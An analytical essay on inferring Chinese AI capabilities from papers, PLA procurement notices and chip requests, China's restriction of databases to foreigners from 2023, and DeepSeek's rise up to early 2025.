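Companies have a reason to publish less as their research becomes more valuable. Papers build a university scientist's reputation, but a company that publishes may give away a method its competitors can copy within weeks. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its March 2023 report on the model. In China, many companies release slightly older models and keep their most advanced commercial ones closed, according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*.

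In ASPI's data, Google produced more highly cited papers on natural language processing than any other institution from 2017 to 2022, but not in 2023. Google may have been holding work back, or its rivals may have published more.

Such secrecy can reverse a ranking, because a company that stops publishing its best work falls in the count just as its lead becomes most valuable. It probably also distorts comparisons between countries. According to CIW, industry produces about a quarter of American AI publications, while government institutions produce a similar share of China's. If companies everywhere became equally secretive, America's total would probably fall further than China's. Wong Leung and colleagues make a related point about military technology, where American research may have moved into classified laboratories earlier than Chinese research did.

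An analyst today could look for a gap like the one Flyorov noticed in the fission papers. It is best to look at a particular team's record, because a national total would hardly change if one team stopped publishing. If a group that used to publish ten papers a year on training methods publishes none, and its members haven't changed jobs, the gap is informative.

### What papers are good for

Of the six questions about a foreign program, papers are most useful for finding out who works there. A paper lists its authors and their employers at the time, and shows what they can do and whom they work with. Researchers later used the author lists on DeepSeek's papers this way. ASPI follows careers through ORCID, a system of identity numbers for researchers, but some scientists don't have a number or forget to use it. Engineers who never publish don't appear in the record at all.

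Papers also give some indication of a government's intentions, because they show where it is putting its scientists. The top institution for research on aircraft engines is the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, which suggests that these engines are a priority for the military.

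## Reading Chinese military procurement notices, from 2021

Research papers can show where a government puts its scientists, but they are poor evidence of what its armed forces want to buy. Since 2021, researchers outside government have looked for that evidence in the purchasing notices of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA launched a public procurement website in October 2005. Lewis (2005), in *PLA Procurement Website*, reported that its official purpose was to promote "integrity, fairness and openness". An officer of the paramilitary police told *China Daily* that it would help end "behind-door" corruption. Visitors could also use the site to file complaints.

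### Why an army advertises

Openness may still help against corruption, but the PLA also publishes AI notices because it needs bidders. The state-owned companies that build China's missiles, ships and aircraft have struggled to develop AI, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET. The PLA therefore looks to commercial firms, many of which have never worked for it and would not otherwise hear about the work. A notice has to include enough detail for these firms to price a bid. This is probably why a secretive military publishes technical details about subjects as sensitive as cyberattacks and satellite tracking.

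Companies have reasons to respond even to notices for small contracts. A public contract can lead to others that the PLA offers by invitation only, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou.

### The 2021 study

CSET began this line of research with *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy. They collected 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They treated requests as a sign of demand and awards as a sign of supply, meaning equipment the PLA had "ostensibly received".

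The records included 18,354 public equipment awards, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. After a closer look, they discarded about a third of these (180) as false matches. For instance, "learning" had picked up military education as well as machine learning. It is harder to estimate how many AI contracts had none of the keywords in their names, because someone would have to read a sample of the other 17,831 awards.

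The 343 contracts that survived made up 1.9 per cent of the public awards. These were the main uses:

| Use | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 |
| Simulation and training | 22 |
| Command and control | 15 |
| Target recognition | 14 |

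The study identified 273 suppliers, of which 166 were private companies. Most of these companies were young and had fewer than 50 employees. Only 8 per cent of the suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists, a useful finding for officials who had concentrated on the big state-owned firms.

The buyers in these "PLA contracts" included state-owned arms makers, which count as extensions of the PLA in the official records. The biggest buyer of AI was one of these companies, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, with 82 of the 343 contracts. Some of its purchases may have been for its own design work.

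The study's best-known number is its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues multiplied the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion by 1.9 per cent, AI's share of public contracts. The 205 AI contracts with published prices averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total. If the other AI contracts cost the same on average and the PLA kept buying at that pace all year, the total would be roughly $120 million. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI's share of the equipment budget equals its share of public contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues called the estimate a floor, but it could be too high, because a small software contract counts as much as a large equipment order. It could also be too low, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret.

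### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues applied a similar method to a larger set of award notices, using a language model to help sort them and extract the details. They found 2,857 AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. At least 3,789 organisations had submitted bids and 1,560 had won a contract. They then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

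Established defence suppliers came out on top. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities with close ties to the arms industry, won 33. But 243 of the 338 repeat winners were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that don't report any state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, although their average contract was worth less than a quarter of a state-owned company's:

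| Kind of supplier | Total value | Average contract | Awards without a published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Some of these companies fit the label "nontraditional" only loosely. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares that year to a group that included its own executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

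They also found that all three groups had won slightly over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and took this as a sign that state-owned firms face real competition. That comparison is weak because each notice lists only the three best bids, and the figures cover only organisations that had already won at least twice, leaving out all the companies that bid and failed.

The PLA published 1,249 AI awards from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. This is a rise of 20 per cent, though the figure in the study is 16 per cent. Comparisons with 2020 are much less reliable because the newer study used a broader definition of AI, which includes data collection and any hardware that might support an AI system.

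### What the PLA asked for

An award notice often gives little more than a project's name, so Probasco and colleagues turned to requests for proposal, which describe what the buyer wants. They gathered more than 9,000 from the same two years. Their category includes open tenders, requests for price quotations, and early announcements of a unit's planned purchases.

The researchers found the AI-related documents by searching for keywords and using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check each document against a written definition. The same model translated the documents into English and extracted the main facts. The researchers checked some of the translations and extractions by hand. They also read a large share of the requests themselves and went back to the Chinese text for their analysis. They don't report an error rate.

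PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines by sound, calculate satellite orbits, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One unit asked for a deepfake system that would collect video, images and text in at least ten languages and put faces from its library onto people in other videos. Another wanted over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Several requests seem to be about the PLA's own people, such as a tool to search phones for signs of gambling.

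Some of the wording was ambiguous. In a notice about satellites, the Chinese term for "target detection" can mean finding something to shoot at or just detecting an object, and an "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. Probasco and colleagues generally included the doubtful cases.

They decided not to count requests by technique or military task, since many notices were vague and others covered several tasks. This was sensible, but it weakens one of their main conclusions, that the PLA emphasises AI that would counter American strengths at sea and in space. Without counts, readers have to accept the researchers' impression of what was common. Any navy with a long coastline would also want to map the seabed and predict waves. The study also assumes that every maritime request has a military or security purpose because the PLA made it.

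### From a notice to a conclusion

Analysts have to infer a lot from notices about decision-support systems, which help commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. One notice in the 2026 study requested software to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to "major international and domestic events". The direct evidence is a PLA unit's notice in Chinese, and the quoted phrases are the researchers' translation.

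The first inference is that the software would use AI. It may well, but a program that plots news events on a map and stores plans doesn't need machine learning. CSET's definition covers any system that "may involve" AI.

The second inference is that such software is a priority for the PLA as a whole, not just for one unit. Probasco and colleagues found several similar requests. In August 2026 a general who heads a PLA engineering university wrote in a leading Chinese military journal that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A general's essay and a purchasing notice are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement gives the inference some support. But the general was writing about what the PLA should do, which suggests that it has not fully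 done it yet.

Third, the study argues that the PLA wants these systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. That idea comes from other research, and the notices provide little evidence for or against it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The United States, Israel and Ukraine have decision-support systems too, so an army that trusted its officers could easily publish the same request.

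The fourth inference, that the PLA bought what it asked for, is only partly supported. The 2025 study lists an award to iFlytek Digital for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and one of about $167,000 to Northwestern Polytechnical University for a "decision control system" that combines people and machines. The PLA evidently pays for work of this kind. But the researchers don't match these awards to particular requests, so the two studies don't show whether the PLA ever found a supplier for the planning software.

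The notices give almost no support for the last inference, that the system works and officers use it. In 2020, the PLA's ground force gave 4Paradigm, a Chinese AI company, a contract for software to support battalion and company commanders, but this shows only that the army chose a supplier. Later notices for maintenance or user training would be better evidence of use, since a unit has little reason to maintain software it never received or has abandoned.

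Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". But they also conclude that the PLA is clearly "experimenting with and prototyping" AI, although a request for a prototype doesn't prove that anyone built one. When the researchers wrote about their findings in *Foreign Affairs*, The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reported that the PLA "is testing" these systems.

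News reports can go further than the procurement records they describe. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarised a report on the PLA's use of Chinese AI models that two US House committees published in November 2026. The verb in the headline is "uses", but the procurement records in the article show that the military sought servers able to run the models. The article also quotes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which CSET researchers had quoted seven months earlier from a March 2025 notice. If the committees' report relies on the same notice, it adds no new evidence on this point.

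### Requests for American chips

In April 2026, as Congress was considering tighter limits on chip sales to China, McFaul and Bresnick published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Companies need a US licence to export H100s to China. Another unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

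These notices are good evidence against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Even a few genuine requests show that some units are willing to try. The notices are much weaker evidence of how many chips the PLA has, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of use. Many other notices require Chinese technology.

For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them named a chip model, and 177 of those named the A100. The records include failed tenders and suppliers who couldn't get the goods, so 177 is not a count of purchases. The largest award WireScreen documented, worth about $55 million, went to a Chinese distributor for a computing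 cluster at the military's National University of Defense Technology. That amount is equal to about a tenth of the value of all the priced awards in CSET's data for 2023 and 2024, so missing a few large contracts can greatly change a total based on public notices.

Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right that $55 million would not buy close to 100,000 leading chips. Its reply is less convincing because the notices suggest that PLA units mostly want to run models that Chinese companies have already trained, which takes far fewer chips than training their own frontier models.

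An independent reading of the notices supports that view. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models from a six-month period in 2025. Private companies had won most of the contracts. As Jamestown acknowledges, these documents are a tiny share of the notices on a website that posts about 25,000 a day. The paper also found that some Chinese military researchers doubted the models, complaining that their tactical advice was unstable and that tests were too small to be reliable. A unit that requests DeepSeek may therefore still decide against using it.

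### What public tenders leave out

Public notices are a biased sample of what the PLA buys. About a quarter of the records in the 2021 study were marked confidential or secret, and some purchases presumably never appear in any list. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among their 9,000 documents, so the PLA must buy those systems through other channels.

The gaps are probably largest in the most sensitive areas. Command and control accounted for only 15 of the 343 AI contracts in 2020, although Chinese strategists expect AI to transform command. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the most important projects were classified. Analysts can infer very little from a lack of notices in a field that the PLA has always kept secret.

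Public tenders also likely overrepresent new companies among the PLA's suppliers, because the PLA advertises partly to find them. A state-owned firm that already does secret work for a missile unit may get its next job without a public notice. If a start-up does well enough to receive invitation-only contracts, those later contracts may not appear in the public record. CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of repeat winners were nontraditional vendors therefore applies to the open market, which may be a small part of military AI procurement.

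The public projects are also small. The 2,090 awards with published values in 2023 and 2024 totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and many requests set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and expects many of the experiments to fail. That seems right for custom software, but a short deadline for cameras or servers may only mean that the supplier has them in stock. If many of the projects are experiments, a count of requests will exaggerate what the PLA eventually gets.

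The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is a poor estimate of the success rate because one project can produce several notices before the award, and some awards never become public. A proper estimate would require following a random sample of requests to see whether each led to an award, a cancellation or no further public notice. American tenders are much easier to follow, but they can also end without an award. CSET's *Examining Key Tech Areas in Government Contracts Data* notes that an agency can ask companies for information and never offer a contract.

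### Notices that readers cannot see

After the 2021 study, CSET released the text of all 343 award notices, with names, suppliers and prices where it had them. *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains that CSET removed contact details and anything that would reveal where the notices came from. The PLA had already replaced some words with rows of Xs. A reader who doubts that an "intelligent" alarm is AI, for example, could still exclude it and recalculate the 1.9 per cent.

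Readers can't do this with the 2026 study. Probasco and colleagues quote many requests but cite none, because the notices are no longer online and the material is sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. The notices disappeared while China was also restricting other public sources, and citing a dead page would not have helped much. But readers can't tell how many requests "several" means, whether they came from one laboratory or many units, or whether a quotation leaves out an important condition. Jamestown's and WireScreen's work makes it more believable that such notices exist, but doesn't confirm the ones CSET quotes.

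CSET's *Letter from the Director* describes using these records to assess what China is going to do before it does it. To show that the notices can do this, someone would have to compare old ones with what China did later. The 343 contracts from 2020 are a good place to start, because they are public and the PLA has had six years to put the equipment into use. For the newer requests, CSET could give an outside researcher a random sample of its saved copies and publish the number of errors the researcher finds.

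## China restricts its databases, from 2023

In June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, in which Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu used the Chinese military's procurement records to study its access to advanced chips designed by American companies. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told Chinese data companies to restrict foreign access to procurement documents, company registrations, patents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported the order that May, citing people who had consulted with Chinese authorities. Schneider and Zhang quote the Journal's report at length in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (2023).

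### What closed, and when

Some of the closures began before the order. In September 2022 Wind Information, China's biggest financial data company, started withholding data from users outside the mainland, according to Zhu and Xie of Reuters in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*. The withheld data included companies' shareholders and ultimate owners, and home and land sales in certain cities. By spring 2023 two company registries, Qichacha and TianYanCha, had also shut out foreign users. Qichacha asked for a Chinese phone number, and TianYanCha opened only on a mainland internet connection, The China Project reported in *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Ownership records matter for military research because a small company that wins a PLA contract may belong to a large arms maker.

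The closure that affected universities most was at China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database. It holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023), and had about 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland. From 1 April 2023, foreign subscribers could no longer download the full text of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents or statistics. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), a protest by the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, lists these four types of content.

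The main journal database stayed open, although the Journal had included academic journals in its account of the order. Access also varied between subscribers. In Hong Kong, Lingnan University Library (2023) told readers they would lose access to master's theses and doctoral dissertations, while HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023) said readers would keep access to both. Both libraries expected the suspension to last three to six months.

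Leading Chinese AI laboratories publish much of their best work in English, so the CNKI cuts probably did little damage to counts of top papers. The cuts did more damage to the study of less prominent institutions. One scholar told Times Higher Education that CNKI may be the only place to find work by good researchers at obscure provincial universities. Dissertations can also describe work that never became a journal article.

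The exact date when procurement records closed is less certain. CSET researchers wrote in Time in 2023 that contracts were among the data foreigners had just lost access to. The notices used in CSET's 2026 study of PLA requests have since gone offline too.

### Think tanks, data laws and company caution

The Journal's sources said that China began restricting databases in earnest after American think-tank reports alarmed senior officials. They named *Silicon Twist* and CSET's catalogue of Chinese programs for recruiting scientists, as well as 2019 testimony to a congressional commission by a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Some Chinese officials complained that think tanks were mining public data to justify a hard line against China, including limits on chip sales. CSET called the loss of CNKI material "dismaying" but said it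 would continue its work.

CNKI's operator cited Chinese rules that had required security reviews of major data exports since 1 September 2022. The regulator said that CNKI held a large amount of personal information and sensitive material on scientific achievements, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. Wind's sales staff also cited the rules, but one of them told a customer that Wind itself would make the final decision on some of the data, ThePrint reported. The restrictions may therefore also have had a commercial motive, since a company that earns most of its money in China has little reason to risk a dispute with its regulator for the sake of foreign subscribers.

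These explanations are compatible, since officials may have used a general law to deal with a particular annoyance. But *Silicon Twist* can't explain all the restrictions, because they covered home sales and census figures, which reveal nothing about military chips, and because Chinese officials had worried about open-source intelligence for years. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets administration about data mining by foreign intelligence services and by Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. The think-tank reports more likely affected which databases officials restricted first. The Journal's sources were also anonymous, and an official who wants foreign researchers to be more cautious has a reason to tell them that their work caused the restrictions.

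### Access by 2026

The best measurement of later access covers government websites. In November 2025 Brussee tried to load all 13,508 of them through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories, trying each site up to three times from each place. From Shanghai, 91 per cent loaded normally, compared with about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan and fewer than half from anywhere else.

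Most of the failures did not look deliberate. Roughly 10 per cent of the sites seemed to block foreigners on purpose. Another 38 to 40 per cent timed out, and these were mostly local sites far from China's main international internet connections. When Brussee traced one of these requests from the Netherlands, it reached China quickly and then bounced between Chinese cities without finding the server. If officials had been using time-outs to hide sensitive regions, Xinjiang and Tibet should have had many, but they did not.

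Brussee also explains why local officials might block foreigners without an order from Beijing. A government website automatically fails its inspection if it leaks state secrets or provokes serious public criticism, and a failure can harm an official's chances of promotion. Inspectors check that pages load within 15 seconds, but they don't have to test this from abroad. A cautious website manager therefore has a reason to block foreign users and almost none to let them in. Anhui province has blocked them consistently since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court since September 2023.

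Commercial databases have not fully reopened either. In November 2025, foreign visitors to Aiqicha, another company registry, still saw a message that it "temporarily" did not support access from outside the mainland. The Wire China also lists a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, which would also affect readers inside China.

News about chips has become less reliable. In the 2025 RUSI commentary *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts wrote that reporting restrictions were making China's progress harder to judge. State media still report some advances. In September 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, celebrated a new generation of Chinese memory chips and Huawei's plans for AI chips through 2029. Analysts can learn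 a lot from such announcements, but they can't assume there has been no progress on topics the announcements omit.

People have also become harder to reach. In 2026 China began requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). InternetUA, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that by September officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives and planned to add more people. Border rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans for citizens who break technology-export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. The internet regulator said that ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from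 leaving over national security* (2026). These rules don't forbid anyone to publish a paper, but engineers may not know which technical conversations count as exporting technology, so it is safer for them to say less.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the change routine. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and another AI company, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI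 from going global* (2026). Foreign analysts should still be able to download some Chinese models, but a delayed release might now mean only that a company is waiting for paperwork.

### Whether to publish

Publishing a good finding from an obscure database shows readers that the database is useful, and those readers may include officials who can close it.

Publishing in full, with links and copies of the documents, lets readers check the work. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group argued in The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because someone will eventually use any data that is open. He is probably right about popular databases, but a less-known source might stay open for years if nobody drew attention to it. When a source closes, other people lose access along with the researcher who gets credit for the report. CNKI's foreign users included scientists who had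 no interest in the PLA and no say in whether *Silicon Twist* came out.

Withholding citations, as CSET did in its 2026 study, makes a source somewhat harder to identify, but readers then have to trust the authors. The protection may be weak, because an official with access to the original notices can search for any distinctive phrase that the study translates. Messingschlager (2026) recommends that China scholars state what they could and couldn't access, compare different kinds of sources, and routinely verify where digital evidence came from. With such a statement, readers would at least know whether a citation is missing because of a dead link or a decision to protect a source.

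Archiving early avoids part of the dilemma, because a researcher who has saved the documents can publish without losing them. But it is hard to know what to save. In 2020 scientists in India published a paper on the origins of COVID-19 that relied on a Chinese student's 2013 master's thesis, which they had found on CNKI. Nobody choosing documents to save in 2013 would have given that thesis priority. Saving everything may breach a licence. Lingnan's library told readers to retrieve what they needed before the cut-off, but also reminded them that it prohibited excessive downloading. An archive also goes out of date, because it lacks any notices published after it was made.

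Saved copies also let researchers see exactly what officials later remove. Brussee writes that after a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, officials took down several of its sources and later put them back without the sensitive parts.

Keeping findings inside government probably protects a source best. But outside experts then can't correct mistakes, and companies can't use the findings to avoid selling to the Chinese military. Officials also lose the ability to cite the findings in public, which the WMD Commission saw as an advantage of open sources.

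Withholding a finding protects a database only if officials would not have closed it anyway. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they will close it within a year if researchers stay quiet, and a 70 per cent chance if someone publishes. Staying quiet then saves the database in one case out of ten, while the public loses the finding in all ten. The breadth of the closures since 2022 suggests that the risk is often high even when researchers publish nothing. For a large database, the best policy is usually to save as much as the licence allows and then publish in full. Withholding makes more sense for a small source that few people know about, especially if its future documents will be more valuable than the ones it already contains.

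Some researchers also hold back because they have family or friends in China. Foreigners can buy some restricted documents from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, or ask colleagues in China to send them, but these workarounds can put other people at risk. In April 2023 lawmakers widened the anti-espionage law to ban the transfer of any information related to national security. Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego warned that this could apply even to public information. A colleague in China who emails a procurement notice may therefore take a greater risk than the foreigner who publishes it.

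### Inferring something from silence

Closures also make missing information less informative. Suppose an analyst suspects that a Chinese military laboratory is secretly building up its computing power, and puts the probability at 10 per cent. The laboratory used to publish notices for servers, but she has found none for a year. (The numbers here are invented.)

She thinks that in normal times there is a 60 per cent chance of such a silence if the laboratory is hiding a build-up, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, because it may have bought all the servers it needs. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her prior odds of 1:9 rise to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

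Now suppose that China has restricted procurement websites generally. Silence is then 90 per cent likely with a secret build-up and 80 per cent likely without one. The ratio falls to 1.125:

| | Silence with a build-up | Silence without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal publication | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| General closure | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 11% |

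The laboratory's silence is now more likely whether or not it is secretly building up, so it is almost useless for telling the two apart. A new notice for ordinary servers would still be informative. With these numbers, it would halve the odds of a secret build-up in either situation and reduce the probability to about 5 per cent.

Schneider expected the closures to make journalists and policymakers "assume the worst". CSET's Tessa Baker similarly warned in The China Project that losing data could lead people to exaggerate China's technical progress based on hearsay. Both had an interest in keeping the data available, but the arithmetic supports their warnings. Someone who still used the old ratio of 3 after a general closure would more than double their estimate of the probability of a secret program because of a change in website policy.

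An analyst can recover some of the lost information by making comparisons. If similar laboratories still publish notices on the same website, it is again unusual for one laboratory to stop. She can also check whether a page loads from inside China. In Brussee's tests, deliberate blocking accounted for only about a fifth of the failures from abroad, and much of it covered whole provinces or cities. If one blocked server hides ten laboratories, their disappearance counts as a single piece of evidence. Flyorov did not face this access problem in 1942, because he could read the journals in which he noticed that fission papers were missing. To interpret a company's choice to leave out one fact, as with DeepSeek's silence about its chips, the analyst needs a separate estimate of how often companies disclose that fact.

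### Planted, exaggerated and concealed claims

Closing a database can make the remaining evidence unrepresentative without making it false. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes a "curated" information space in which many sources stay open because they serve the authorities' political interests. An analyst could confirm that every available document is genuine and still get the wrong impression.

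Deliberate deception, such as planting false claims for foreign analysts to find, is a separate problem. There seems to be no well-established public case of Chinese officials planting a false claim about AI, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a successful plant would not be publicly known. Still, the possibility alone isn't a reason to dismiss an inconvenient document. An analyst who suspects a plant needs to explain who would benefit from it and what independent evidence contradicts it.

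Exaggeration is better documented, particularly in chipmaking. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* discusses Xizhi, a Chinese project to make a machine that draws chip patterns with a beam of electrons. Its backers advertised it heavily, but CSIS thinks it will most likely have limited commercial payoff. Local governments, universities and companies exaggerate because good news brings them recognition and money from Beijing. Their main audience is often Chinese officials, so they can mislead foreign analysts without intending to. CSIS adds that some announcements are also meant as messages to Washington. Chinese leaders have reasons to dislike exaggeration too. According to Ye's *Chinese state media pushes back on chip nationalism*, the state news agency Xinhua once warned that overhyping progress in chips could create "misguided confidence".

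Officials have also hidden achievements and plans. During a trade dispute with the United States, censors ordered Chinese news outlets to stop mentioning "Made in China 2025", the government's plan to become a high-tech power, according to two people at those outlets cited in WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*. The plan was already public, so the order could hide only how much Beijing still talked about it. Someone counting press mentions might have concluded that the government was losing interest.

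The second case began when a Beijing official said in a broadcast interview that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had finished designing an advanced 3-nanometre chip. The broadcaster soon removed the video from its website, but the news had already spread, according to All About Industries. The deletion is better evidence that the subject was delicate than that the official was right, because a broadcaster might delete a true statement that was sensitive or a false one that was embarrassing.

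## DeepSeek's rise and what its staff and hiring records showed, 2023–2025

DeepSeek made public much of what outsiders needed to judge it, even as Chinese officials were closing databases to foreigners. Between its founding in 2023 and January 2025, the company published five research papers and let anyone download its models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave two long interviews. Its success still surprised the White House, investors and many American AI specialists.

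### What was public before January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used computer models to trade. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 profile for the Chinese business publication Waves, the journalist Yu Lili reported that the fund had started an AI company in 2019 and built a computer with 1,100 chips. Two years later it spent a billion yuan on a second one, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Many people in the industry thought 10,000 was the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and a Chinese magazine reported that no more than five companies in China had that many.

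Liang told Yu that the new company would try to build artificial general intelligence, leave applications to others, and publish most of its results. It had begun hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and was borrowing some staff from High-Flyer.

DeepSeek then released a series of models, and compared each with its competitors in the accompanying paper:

| Date | Model | DeepSeek's own assessment |
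|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | Better than GPT-3.5 in open-ended conversation |
| May 2024 | V2 | Among the best open-weight models |
| June 2024 | Coder-V2 | Comparable to GPT-4 Turbo at programming |
| December 2024 | V3 | Comparable to leading closed models |
| January 2025 | R1 | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 at reasoning |

V2 attracted attention because it was cheap to use. DeepSeek charged one yuan for a million tokens (words or parts of words), about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024 and quoted the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, who thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that Chinese models would matter as much as Chinese drones and electric cars.

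Liang also told her a good deal about his plans. He said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He named mathematics and programming as one of three main lines of research, because a model can teach itself in subjects where answers can be checked. Six months later, DeepSeek described training R1 largely this way, by rewarding it for solving problems.

In November 2024, Jordan Schneider's newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of the interview. The introduction to the piece, *Deepseek*, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and said that a preview of R1 had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. It also cited an analyst's guess that DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, although the company had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 A100s.

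Less was on record about the company itself. Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* noted that Liang's interviews were perhaps the only first-person accounts of DeepSeek. Yu had conducted both, so most of what foreigners knew about the company's aims and culture came from Liang's answers to a single journalist.

### The surprise

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 18 per cent, erasing $589 billion of its market value (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). They regained about 9 per cent the next day. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, and his press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). Meyer, in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI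 service DeepSeek* (2025), wrote that the administration seemed as unprepared as investors. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Congress in April that he too was "stunned" (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025).

Katrina Mulligan handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. "What we didn't expect", she said, was that the first laboratory to do so would be Chinese (The Washington Times, 2025).

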